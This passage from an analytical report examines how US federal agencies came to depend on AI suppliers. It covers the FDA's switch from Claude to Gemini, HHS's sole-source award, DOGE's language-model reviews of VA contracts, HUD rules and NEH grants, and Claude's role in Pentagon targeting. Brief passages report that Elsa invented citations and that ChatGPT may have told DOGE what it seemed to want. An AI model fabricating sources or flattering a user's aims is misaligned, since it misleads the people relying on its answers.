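The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of HHS, faced a harder change. Its chatbot Elsa, launched in June 2025, helps staff review drug applications and other documents. According to *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini* (Chew and Yang, 2026), the consulting firm Deloitte built Elsa around Claude in Amazon's government cloud. Chew and Yang, who advise companies that submit applications to the FDA, warned that Elsa's search, prompts and document handling would all need re-engineering and new tests.

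The FDA ran Claude and Gemini side by side for a time. On 2 March HHS told staff to stop using the department's own Claude service, but NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* reports that one FDA employee could still reach Claude through Elsa. According to a banner on an internal website, Gemini was already available in Elsa and would become its main model. In May the agency released Elsa 4.0, which runs in Google's cloud, so it had changed both its model and its cloud provider in two to three months. It had a head start, because it could hardly have added Gemini to Elsa in the three days between Trump's order and the banner.

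The FDA announced the new version without saying what the move would cost or comparing Gemini's answers with Claude's. An FDA employee told NOTUS that reviewers had spent a year learning to write prompts, and that dropping Claude would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". The same employee thought Gemini was no substitute for serious scientific work. This is one person's view from the first days of the change, and someone used to Claude would probably have found any new model worse at first. Reviewers had also complained that Elsa invented citations when it ran on Claude, so the old version did not set a high standard.

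Chew and Yang also warned that if reviewers used both models on one application, the official record might contain conflicting analyses, which a company could use to challenge the FDA's decision in court. Their articles date from March, when the move had barely begun, and cite no case of this happening.

Elsa was also easier to move because the FDA had connected little to it. Chew and Yang describe a system that drew on the agency's internal documents, but a reviewer quoted in NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* said Elsa had no access to agency files. Both accounts could be true if Elsa searched general guidance but not the files on individual products. Either way, staff mostly had to upload documents themselves, and they could upload the same ones to Gemini.

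The FDA would find it harder to change supplier again, because with Elsa 4.0 it introduced custom agents and began linking the chatbot to HALO, a new platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data sources. Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's chief AI officer, said that staff used to bring data to Elsa, but "now, Elsa sits on top of our data." Another model could use these links if they belong to HALO, which the agency controls, but the FDA would have to rebuild many of them if they depend on Google's own tools.

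### The health department's sole-source award

HHS, the FDA's parent department, gave Claude to all its staff in December 2025 under the $1 offer. It had rolled out ChatGPT a couple of months earlier, according to FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*. When Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, the department's AI leaders received notice of the shutdown within an hour of his post. An agency leader told The Hill that thousands of employees had a few hours to save their chats and coding projects, and that people lost both. The leader said a gradual phase-out would have been merely "annoying". An HHS spokesperson confirmed in Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting* that ChatGPT and Gemini stayed available.

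Much of that loss was temporary. TechRadar's *'Orwellian Notion'* (2026) reports that when access returned in early April, HHS told staff their earlier conversations and data were back as well. By then the department had gone about five weeks without its main Claude service. The hours staff had spent redoing work in the meantime were still lost, and HHS has not published an estimate of them.

On 19 October 2026, twelve days before the $1 offer ended, HHS gave notice that it would buy Claude through a *sole-source award*, a contract given to one company without open competition. Alder (2026), in *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, reported that the department described this as a limited award to continue service until it could hold a competition. HHS argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which it listed as chat, drafting, summarisation, data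 analysis, access to applications and administrative controls.

ChatGPT and Gemini can do everything on that list. HHS ruled them out by defining the requirement as "continuity of the existing Claude deployment", which only Anthropic's product can satisfy. By that reasoning, any agency could avoid competition for any software it already used.

Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who had criticised the $1 deals, told Alder that the notice looked as if HHS was admitting that it depended on Claude. She said that if HHS found switching too troublesome or expensive, it had negotiated poorly despite many warnings. She also questioned the claim of uniqueness, because HHS had described fairly general chatbot services. She suspected that its real reasoning was "this is going to be a pain, so let's just keep it going", which is not a normal justification for skipping competition.

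HHS had a reasonable case for a short extension. Its staff had already lost Claude abruptly once that year, and without a new contract they might have lost it again on 31 October. But HHS had known since it adopted Claude that the offer would expire in 2026, so it could have started the competition earlier. The five weeks without Claude in spring also weaken the claim that no other product would do, because they are evidence that the department could keep operating with other chatbots, although nobody has measured how much its work suffered. The notice is therefore good evidence that the switching cost was high enough to affect a purchase, but weak evidence of dependence in the stricter sense of being unable to do the work acceptably without Anthropic.

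For the longer term, HHS plans a *blanket purchase agreement* with several suppliers of frontier models, which sets terms in advance so that offices can place orders as they need them. When Alder reported the plan, it was unclear whether the competition had opened, and the report gave no price or end date for the interim award. Eight days after the notice, GSA announced its new discount on Claude with no minimum purchase, so HHS could extend its use of Claude without committing to a large volume. The planned agreement will make it easier to leave a supplier only if offices move orders between suppliers instead of all continuing to order what they already use.

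Tillipman warned in a March 2026 paper that agencies would lose their bargaining power by the first renewal. This applies to exit terms as well as prices, because a supplier has a reason to agree to help with a later exit while it is trying to win a customer, and much less reason once the customer is settled.

HHS fits this argument fairly well. It adopted a nearly free product, its staff came to rely on it, and within a year it was asking to skip competition. The discounts at renewal fit less well, as does how quickly Treasury and State left Claude. Tillipman is probably right that agencies should secure a way to leave at the start. So far, though, switching appears inconvenient enough to delay competition, but there is little sign that suppliers have used this to charge more.

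### Measures meant to keep exit possible

M-25-22, the White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, asks agencies to guard against lock-in with contract terms such as the portability of data and models, the transfer of knowledge from the supplier, and clear pricing. These terms help an agency export its files, prompts and chat records, which matters a great deal, as HHS staff found when they had only hours to save their work. But the agency can't take Claude or ChatGPT with it, because the companies do not release those models, and it still needs to test its prompts on the new model. The memorandum's requirements apply only to solicitations from about October 2025. HHS took up Claude that December under an offer that dated from August, so the requirements may not have covered that deal. In October 2026 the department still argued that only Claude would do, which suggests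 that it had no strong exit terms or that the terms did too little to make switching easier.

GSA has proposed a standard clause for AI contracts. A March 2026 version would have let agencies use AI products for any lawful purpose, The Hill reported. Such a term would limit a supplier's power to restrict how agencies use its product, but would not make changing supplier any cheaper. GSA published a revised version as a proposed rule in June and received more than 75 comments by the August deadline (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

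One of the main objections concerned *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The proposal would require a contractor to pass some of its obligations on to the model's maker. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, argued that the publisher of an open model may have no relationship with the government and never see its data, so it could not meet those obligations and the rule would shut such models out of government contracts. Palantir, whose software lets customers use other companies' models, objected that platform providers would instead have to answer for models they do not control. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule, saying the agency had no authority to issue it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, said its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality or stop commercial providers from having people review content.

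These companies have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Palantir and Microsoft, which also objected, sell access to models made by others. But their point about open models is convincing, because someone who publishes a model for free has little reason to accept federal contract terms. Some companies also warned that they might seek government business outside GSA. If agencies lost access to open models and to platforms that carry several models because of the rule, they would lose two of the easiest ways to change supplier.

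GSA's platform, USAi, makes changing supplier easier, because an agency can change models there without a new purchase or new accounts. USAi is no longer free, and its platform fee works like an insurance premium. Suppose an agency expects to change supplier once every five years, at a cost of $1 million if it buys directly or $200,000 if it uses the platform. The platform then saves it an average of $160,000 a year, so it should be willing to pay a fee of up to that amount. Few agencies are likely to make this calculation while they can buy Gemini directly for 47 cents. The fee may therefore lead some of them to choose single-supplier products, where switching costs build up.

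Another weakness of USAi is that, like any central platform, it replaces some dependence on suppliers with dependence on the office that runs it. GSA removed Claude from USAi on the day of Trump's order, so every agency on the platform lost the model at once, whatever its own officials would have chosen. Users could switch immediately to the other models, as the platform is meant to allow.

Open-weight models offer stronger protection against a supplier's decisions. Once an agency has downloaded one, the developer cannot raise its price, change it without notice or switch it off. In a July 2026 letter, more than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, described open models as a way to avoid lock-in to one provider. Agencies would still need computers to run the model, security approval for the system around it, and people to maintain it. If they hired a cloud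 company for all this, they might become locked in to that company instead. The White House planned to review only closed models for security risks, according to a New York Times report that Will cited, so agencies could not count on that review when choosing an open one.

In-house technical staff make all the other measures more useful, because someone has to test the new model, rewrite the prompts and rebuild the connections. At the State Department, an internal analytics centre led the design of StateChat. For such work, the department's guide for other agencies, as summarised by ExecutiveGov, allows two to three years for groundwork on data and strategy, then four to six months each for the first and second test versions. It allows another four to six weeks for launch, six to eight months to get staff using the tool, four to six months for more advanced functions and six to eight weeks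 for a final assessment. If each stage follows the last, an agency needs roughly 20 to 30 months after the groundwork.

An agency can't assemble such a team after it learns it must leave a supplier, and federal job cuts in 2025 made technical staff harder to keep. The State Department could change models in a week because it had done most of the work years before. But StateChat also relies on Palantir software, which would probably be much harder to replace than Claude.

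## AI tools in the federal efficiency drive

An agency with technical staff can leave a supplier more easily, but in 2025 the government was cutting staff and using AI to help decide what else to cut. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team that President Trump set up in January 2025 to reduce federal spending, staff and rules, did much of this work. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, ran it until the end of May. In February, Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants with DOGE's help. Few agencies could read all of theirs in that time, so some DOGE staff used language models to review them.

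### The Veterans Affairs contract script

Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, joined DOGE's team at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) on 17 March 2025. He finished the first version of a contract-review script the next day, using AI to write some of the code. ProPublica (2025) obtained the script and its results and showed them to half a dozen experts, who all called the script flawed.

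The script ran the first 10,000 characters of each contract, usually just the opening pages, through an OpenAI model twice. The first pass was to extract facts such as the contract number and total value, and the second was to decide whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that VA could cancel. The main test was whether the contract directly supported patient care. The opening instructions, reproduced in ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, were to spare medical record systems. Later ones were to flag work that VA staff could easily do themselves, and anything related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). They did not define DEI or the "core medical" services that the model was supposed to protect.

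The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, a total of more than $37 billion. Some were actually worth as little as $35,000. The script did not need the model to find these values, because the correct ones were in a public database. Lavingia blamed a lack of time and proper tools. He said he had to use an older model that VA already had under contract, though the experts noted that OpenAI's models could process more than 50 times as much text as he gave this one.

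A newer model might have avoided those errors, but it would have had the same instructions. The script flagged contracts for VA's internet service because an internet connection is several steps removed from treating a patient. It also flagged a contract to maintain the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely. The model found none of the facts it was asked for in that contract, but flagged it because nothing in the text showed that the work was essential. Lavingia and his colleagues revised the instructions after earlier runs, but according to ProPublica, every correction dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, not ones it had flagged by mistake.

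The script marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", and Lavingia gave VA employees a list with those contracts at the top. He said people corrected the wrong values and reviewed every contract before VA cancelled it. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. VA also said its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. But employees said they could not see who made the final choice. Earlier that year, before Lavingia arrived, some had only hours to defend a contract, and one internal email limited the defence to 255 characters.

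VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts. ProPublica later reported that Democrats on the Senate committee that oversees the department had counted 655 and found significant errors in VA's lists. At least two dozen of the cancelled contracts were on Lavingia's list, including one to maintain a gene sequencer used in cancer research. That is about 1% of the contracts he flagged, but the real number is probably higher, because VA would not say which contracts it had cancelled. VA might also have cancelled some of the two dozen without the script. There is strong evidence that the tool was unreliable, but much less evidence of how much it affected VA's decisions.

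### Deregulation at the housing department

In July 2025 the Washington Post described a DOGE presentation about an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" that would examine roughly 200,000 federal rules and find about 100,000 to remove. According to an extract in The Jackpot's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*, the tool would do most of this work, with some feedback from staff. Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool* reports that agencies had until 1 September to complete their lists of rules to remove, and that DOGE thought this would take each agency less than four weeks.

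According to the presentation, the tool had made decisions on 1,083 sections of rules at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in under two weeks and had written all the deregulation documents at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Three HUD employees confirmed to the Post that their department had recently used it.

Records released in 2026 describe what appears to be the same tool under the name SweetREX, after its developer, Christopher Sweet. He told colleagues that it ran mainly on Google's Gemini, according to WIRED's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming*. The tool compared each HUD rule with the law behind it and recommended keeping the rule or deleting all or part of it. HUD's policy staff then marked whether they agreed, and lawyers reviewed the result. Staff who disagreed had to explain why, and according to the instructions released by HUD (2026), their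 explanations would be used to draft the formal notice of the rule change.

HUD's staff therefore had the final say, at least on paper. But FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reported that their instructions were to treat the proposed eliminations as "the default case". Keeping a rule thus took more work than eliminating it. If the tool wrongly marks 100 sections for deletion and hurried reviewers catch 80 of them, the other 20 still go forward. The administration also chose which rules to look for. The tool targeted rules that imposed costs on private companies, limited business innovation or used racial classifications, according to the records described in Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026).

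Thubron reports in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* that a HUD employee told the Post the tool had misread the law. An earlier spreadsheet gave each rule a percentage for how far it departed from the law, and WIRED could not tell how the tool had calculated it. DOGE also wanted the tool to apply *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that requires judges to decide for themselves whether an agency has stayed within its legal powers. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the decision was too recent and too vague for a language model to apply sensibly. That objection is weaker now because models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, but the default of deletion would cause trouble with any model.

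DOGE's time estimates were also doubtful. It claimed that officials needed about 36 hours to review 100,000 public comments on a proposed rule, and that SweetREX would cut this to 2.4 hours. Thirty-six hours would allow 1.3 seconds per comment. Many comments are copies of the same letter, but the former Labor Department employee said such reviews often took weeks even when the department was in a hurry. If so, the tool might save more time than DOGE claimed, but DOGE knew little about the work it proposed to automate.

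It is unclear whether HUD has changed any rule because of SweetREX. The department does not list the tool in its public inventory of AI uses and did not answer FedScoop's questions. The administration said in July 2025 that the deregulation work was at a preliminary stage, according to The Independent's *DOGE plans to use AI to identify 50% of 200,000 federal regulations* (2025).

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

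The fullest record of DOGE's methods comes from a lawsuit over the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that pays for research, books, museums and archives. In early April 2025 DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. The scholars and associations who sued obtained DOGE's emails and spreadsheets and questioned its staff under oath. Judge Colleen McMahon set out what they found in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

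NEH staff first rated the grants awarded under President Biden by how closely they related to DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology", the subjects that Trump's orders singled out. Two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before. Fox gave ChatGPT the spreadsheet's short description of each grant that NEH staff had rated as unrelated to these subjects and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and an explanation of under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and neither man read the grant applications.

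Almost anything can relate "at all" to diversity or inclusion. ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, old radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, and a scholarly edition of Roman laws. It also answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, though its explanation mentioned only plastics, waste and city officials. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants. That is plausible, since chatbots tend to give users the answer they seem to want, but the wording of the question would by itself explain many of the answers.

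Fox added ChatGPT's answers to the lists he gave Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, without telling him where they came from. McDonald noticed some of the explanations made no sense and asked DOGE to spare those grants. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. The government could not name a case in which Fox had disagreed with a DEI label from ChatGPT and kept the grant.

ChatGPT probably had less effect on which grants survived than this suggests. It mainly gave DOGE a written reason for cuts that it was going to make anyway. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and labelled 1,057 of them as DEI. It spared only about 40 of the grants awarded under Biden, so a grant without the label was about ten times as likely to be cancelled as kept. Fox had also begun by searching for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and had sorted grants under headings that included "Craziest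 Grants".

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful on three grounds. They punished grant holders for viewpoints that the administration disliked, which violated the First Amendment. They also violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE had selected grants by characteristics such as race, sex and religion. And Congress had given DOGE no authority over NEH grants. The government argued that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and pointing out that DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers.

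The ruling does not stop agencies from using AI to review grants. The outcome would probably have been the same if staff had sorted the grants by hand, because the court objected to the criteria and to DOGE's lack of authority. Judge McMahon ordered the government to reverse the cancellations. The government appealed on 6 July, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

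The use of ChatGPT might never have become public without the lawsuit. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of its decision, and none mentioned AI. After McMahon ordered it to search properly, it produced about 3,700 more, which described the keyword searches and the ChatGPT prompts. People who lose a grant or contract this way cannot challenge the AI's reasoning unless they know an AI was involved.

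### Rules drafted with Gemini

Officials at the Department of Transportation (DOT) planned to use AI to write new rules as well as to find old ones to remove. In December 2025 the department showed more than 100 employees how Gemini could draft a regulation. The presenter took a topic from the audience, typed in keywords and got back a document that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the formal announcement of a planned rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the rule itself. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work and staff would do the rest.

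Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues that they should need no more than 20 minutes to get a draft from Gemini. He wanted rules to go from idea to draft ready for White House review in 30 days, although complex ones normally take months or years. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. By then the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

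Twenty minutes is a believable time for drafting a rule's text, but officials also have to decide what the rule should require, check it against existing law and answer the public's objections. Courts can strike down a rule that is not based on reasoned decisions, so a department that rushes these steps may lose the time it saved to litigation. DOT's rules also cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals. Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules.

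Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thought agencies should try these tools but be sceptical of the results. That seems right. A draft that experts rework thoroughly could save them a lot of routine writing, if the department still has enough experts and gives them enough time. Zerzan called DOT the "point of the spear" for AI-drafted rules across the government, but four senior technology officials in the administration said they knew of no such plan, and one dismissed the claim as marketing.

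### What the suppliers gained

Political staff gained the most from these AI tools. A few people with little experience could go through thousands of contracts, grants or rules and produce a reason for cancelling each one, faster than career officials could respond. At the National Endowment for the Humanities, they used this speed to take decisions away from the agency's head.

OpenAI and Google gained very little by comparison. Nothing in the court record or the press reports suggests that either company chose the targets, wrote the prompts or got a favourable decision in return. Their sales were also tiny. AI use is billed by tokens, which are short pieces of text, and 10,000 characters is roughly 2,500 tokens. Reading the first 10,000 characters of each of VA's roughly 76,000 contracts twice would take about 380 million tokens, which would cost $380 at an illustrative price of $1 per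 million.

DOGE could also have changed models easily. Fox's question would have worked in any chatbot, and Lavingia published his script so that others could adapt it. This evidence suggests that the companies that made the models had no say in the cuts.

Musk ran DOGE while owning xAI, which wanted federal customers. Reuters reported in May 2025 that DOGE staff were using a customised version of xAI's Grok to analyse government data and had encouraged Department of Homeland Security officials to use it. The department denied that DOGE had pushed its employees towards any particular product.

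Federal law makes it a crime for an executive-branch employee to take part personally and substantially in a government matter that affects their own finances, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. The law covers temporary appointees such as Musk. He owned xAI while DOGE staff used Grok, but he would have broken the law only if he had taken part in the decision to use it, for example by telling an agency to adopt it. Reuters did not establish that he had.

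The reports about Grok are concerning even if no one broke the law. Access to federal data could be worth far more to an AI company than a subscription fee, and an agency official might find it hard to refuse a product owned by Musk while he was deciding on job cuts. But the tools at VA, HUD and NEH ran on models from OpenAI and Google, two of xAI's main competitors, which is evidence against the idea that DOGE worked mainly to sell xAI's products. When xAI made its 42-cent offer to all agencies in September 2025, Musk had been out of government for almost four months, and xAI's rivals already had similar deals.

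### Fewer staff and more need for AI

Suppliers may gain more in the long run from the staff cuts themselves. By January 2026, DOT had lost a net total of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump's return to office. ProPublica found in federal data that more than 100 of them were attorneys. A 7% loss does not make a department helpless, but attorneys do much of the work on new rules, and DOT was losing them just as its general counsel wanted rules written much faster.

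Suppose an office of 50 attorneys writes 25 rules a year. It loses 10 attorneys, which would cut its output to 20 rules, but AI brings it back up to 25. Losing the AI at this point would leave the office five rules short, a manageable shortfall. But suppose its leaders see how well this works and cut another 20 attorneys, and AI again makes up the difference. The remaining 20 attorneys could write only 10 rules a year without AI, so the office would depend on it for most of its work.

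The government would then depend on AI companies as a group more than on any one of them, and ending that dependence would mean hiring attorneys and waiting years for them to learn the work. Staff cuts also remove some of the people who could judge the quality of a supplier's product.

The errors of 2025 are weak evidence for this argument, because NEH and VA still had people who could recognize them. McDonald spotted the bad explanations at NEH, and VA employees corrected the false contract values. The mistakes that got through at NEH did so because DOGE overruled the experts. An agency that had already lost those people would have made the same mistakes without anyone noticing, but so far that is mostly a concern about the future.

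The efficiency drive's use of AI may matter most at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which receives more than 2 million disability claims a year and took an average of 130 days to decide one. In a March 2025 email obtained by ProPublica, a senior official told DOGE that a small pilot had cut the processing time for 3% of recent claims to below 30 days, and that VA wanted to use AI and other automation to raise this share to 30% and then further. The same month, DOGE staff proposed consolidating the claims department by relying more on AI. Officials were then aiming to cut about 80,000 of VA's nearly 500,000 jobs, though VA later settled for about 30,000 departures.

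At 30%, about 600,000 claims a year would go through the faster process. That figure overstates VA's need for frontier models, because simpler software could handle some of the claims. If VA lost the AI but still had its claims staff, veterans would wait longer for a while. If it had let the staff go, hundreds of thousands of veterans could be waiting with nobody left to decide their claims, and officials would be reluctant to upset the companies that could clear the backlog.

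## Frontier models in defence and intelligence work

DOGE's scripts would have worked with almost any company's model, but the military has had less choice. When the United States went to war with Iran in 2026, its main AI system for planning strikes relied on one frontier model, Anthropic's Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said that he could not easily have switched to another. For unclassified office work, Pentagon staff can now choose between three companies' chatbots.

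### How the companies entered military work

In 2018 Google left Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to bring AI to military users, after its employees protested. Palantir, a data analytics company, replaced it and is still the programme's main industrial partner, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. By the end of 2025, Google had accepted a new military AI contract and was supplying the first chatbot on the Pentagon's internal platform.

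Anthropic got into classified work through partners. On 7 November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon's cloud business announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's software, according to TechPowerUp's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024). Palantir already had approval to handle secret data and Amazon provided the computers, so Anthropic did not have to build a secure network or win over each military command by itself.

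Maginative's *Anthropic, Palantir, and AWS Partner to Bring Claude AI Models* noted that Meta had just opened its Llama models to defence users. Llama is open-weight, so military users can run it without Meta, whereas they access Claude through a cloud provider.

Anthropic later built Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. By July 2025, agencies across the national security community were using them on Amazon's infrastructure, according to Anthropic. That month Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose work includes nuclear deterrence, was preparing to give more than 10,000 staff access to Claude. The Pentagon also used Anthropic's technology outside Palantir's software to analyse imagery and other intelligence, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a New York Times explainer.

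The companies attached conditions to this work. In June 2025 an OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that the company's policies prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons (*‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*, 2025). Anthropic's terms restricted the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's terms at first but later objected to them, which led to the break between the two in 2026.

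### What a $200 million ceiling is worth

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed agreements with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July, each worth up to $200 million. The CDAO wanted the companies to develop AI agents for office work and military operations. The four companies compete for individual orders, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025).

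A ceiling is the most that the Pentagon may spend under an agreement, and it can spend far less. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* noted that the four awards would total $800 million only if the office exercised every option.

The amount the Pentagon has legally committed, or *obligated*, is a better guide than the ceiling to how much it is buying. For OpenAI, that was just under $2 million, or 1% of the ceiling, according to *HQ08832590012*, an entry in HigherGov's database of federal contracts. By the end of March 2026, the Pentagon had added one dollar and extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027.

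The Pentagon initially obligated the same amount to Anthropic and Google. Their entries date from August 2025, a month after the awards, so the Pentagon may have committed more since. A fourth entry, HigherGov's *HQ08832590015*, is for an award of the same size to a company called AIQ Phase. This is probably xAI's award, although the entry doesn't name xAI.

OpenAI got more from a much less publicised agreement. In October 2025 US Cyber Command, which runs military operations on computer networks, signed a one-year, $3.5 million deal with the company for training on an AI platform. HigherGov, a public database, shows that the command obligated the full amount. Total military spending on frontier models is probably well above these figures, because agencies also pay for models through Palantir and cloud providers, and the database may leave out classified purchases.

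Even the full $200 million would have been only 2% of the $10 billion in annual revenue that OpenAI reported in mid-2025, so the company could afford to lose the contract. The Pentagon would have gained little leverage by threatening to withhold the money. But the awards also brought access to military users and a chance at larger contracts later.

All four are prototype *other transaction agreements*, flexible contracts that the Pentagon uses to develop new technology without following all the normal purchasing rules, as Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* explains. Section 4022 of Title 10 of the US Code lets the Pentagon follow a successful prototype with a production contract, without a new competition if it originally chose the company competitively. HigherGov lists these awards as competed. If OpenAI completes its prototype, for example, the Pentagon could give it a much larger order without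 inviting other bids.

This gives the four companies an advantage over any that missed the 2025 round, such as Meta. It protects them much less from each other, because the Pentagon can still choose whichever it prefers or hold a new competition.

These agreements also save time. Cameron Stanley, who heads CDAO, said that other transactions and online marketplaces had cut the time to select a supplier from months to less than ten days, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). On one marketplace, a company can satisfy the competition requirement with a five-minute video. But the whole process, from the first announcement to permission to run on the department's networks, could still take 18 months. Stanley called the final permissions a bottleneck and said they were very hard to get around. If the Pentagon replaced a supplier, most of the wait would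 come after it had chosen the new one.

### Models on classified networks

The Pentagon sorts cloud services by *Impact Level*. Level 5 is the highest for unclassified data and covers sensitive non-public material, such as personnel files or supply plans. Level 6 covers data classified up to secret. Top secret work, which includes much of what the intelligence agencies do, needs stronger protection.

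Michael said the department does secret and top secret work in an *air-gapped* cloud, which has no connection to outside networks. He gave this as a reason the Pentagon could not rely on commercial data centres alone, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). The Pentagon asked for close to $30 billion for fiscal year 2027 to buy AI supercomputers and modernise the infrastructure that powers them. Owning more computers would reduce its dependence on cloud companies, but it would still need someone's models to run on them.

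When a model runs on an air-gapped network, its developer can't remotely read users' questions, change the model or switch it off. To update the model, the developer has to deliver a new version, which someone installs inside the network after security checks. On a connected government cloud, the developer may be able to do more, depending on how the cloud provider has set up the service and what the contract allows.

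A supplier can still withdraw more slowly, by refusing to provide newer versions or to renew a licence. Stanley said the Pentagon would rather pay for a licence than own and develop software itself, which saves it work but leaves it with fewer rights when the licence ends. An old model would also become less useful as its training data aged, a drawback the State Department accepted when it moved to GPT-4.1.

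These barriers gave Anthropic a long lead. Palantir's commercial customers can choose among many companies' models, but few models had approval for classified networks. CSIS found that Anthropic was the first frontier company to deploy its models there, and that Claude had provided all the language-model functions in the Pentagon's main targeting system. "We were single-threaded on one vendor," Michael said. He explained that connecting to classified systems takes much more work than connecting to a public cloud, so he could not easily bring in other models.

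Michael was arguing for more suppliers, so he had a reason to stress how bad the old arrangement was. But he was also admitting a weakness in his own department during its dispute with the supplier involved, which makes his statement some of the best evidence of dependence on a single frontier company anywhere in the government. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to supply technology for classified networks. When CSIS published its analysis, it was unclear which of these companies' models, if any, would be available in the targeting system.

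### Palantir and the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, collects data from drones, satellites, radar and other sources and puts it on one map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets, and human analysts check the labels. A user can then compare the aircraft or weapons that could reach a target, order a strike and watch the result. According to CSIS, the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times as many as would have been possible before it existed.

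Analysts use language models through Palantir's interface. An analyst types a question, Palantir's software passes it to the model along with relevant data, and the answer appears in the same window. Analysts can also ask about documents they upload, or build assistants and small automated tools without writing code. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said language models could find patterns in thousands of detections and suggest courses of action.

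Michael has said that people still choose the targets "independent of AI" and that AI helps decide when to strike them. This is hard to reconcile with Pentagon demonstrations in which users select targets that AI has detected. He may have meant only the formal target lists that specialists prepare in advance.

Palantir is an integrator, a company that connects other companies' products to a customer's data and ways of working. This makes it easier for the Pentagon to replace a model, because the data connections, maps and permissions belong to Palantir's software and most of them can stay in place. Engineers would still have to test every prompt and automated tool with the new model, much more carefully than they would for office use, because a mistake could affect a strike. Palantir describes its software as compatible with many models. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, was more cautious in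 March 2026, when he said the company's products were integrated with Anthropic and would "probably" work with other language models in future.

The same design makes Palantir itself very hard to replace. Stanley said in September 2026 that Maven had taken over from "six, eight, ten" older systems, and that the Pentagon was extending it to logistics, supply chains and budgets. If the Pentagon shuts the older systems down, it will have fewer to fall back on. A new integrator would also have to connect to all of Maven's data sources again. In 2024, Maven drew on 179 of them at just one headquarters, Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East.

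Staffing has adapted to Maven too. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a well-regarded targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people in its targeting cell instead of more than 2,000. If the corps lost Maven in the middle of a war, it could not find and train that many people. But most of these exercises took place before Claude was available in Palantir's classified software, so this dependence is mainly on Palantir and computer vision.

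An anonymous official quoted by CSIS estimated that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models provided a further fivefold increase. If the two gains multiply, targeting is 50 times faster with both. Losing the language model would cut that to ten times, a severe loss but still far better than the old method. Losing Palantir's whole platform would return planners to the old method, with fewer people and fewer of the old tools. These are one official's figures, and the true effect surely varies from task to task, but they illustrate why losing Palantir would probably harm the Pentagon more than losing any single model.

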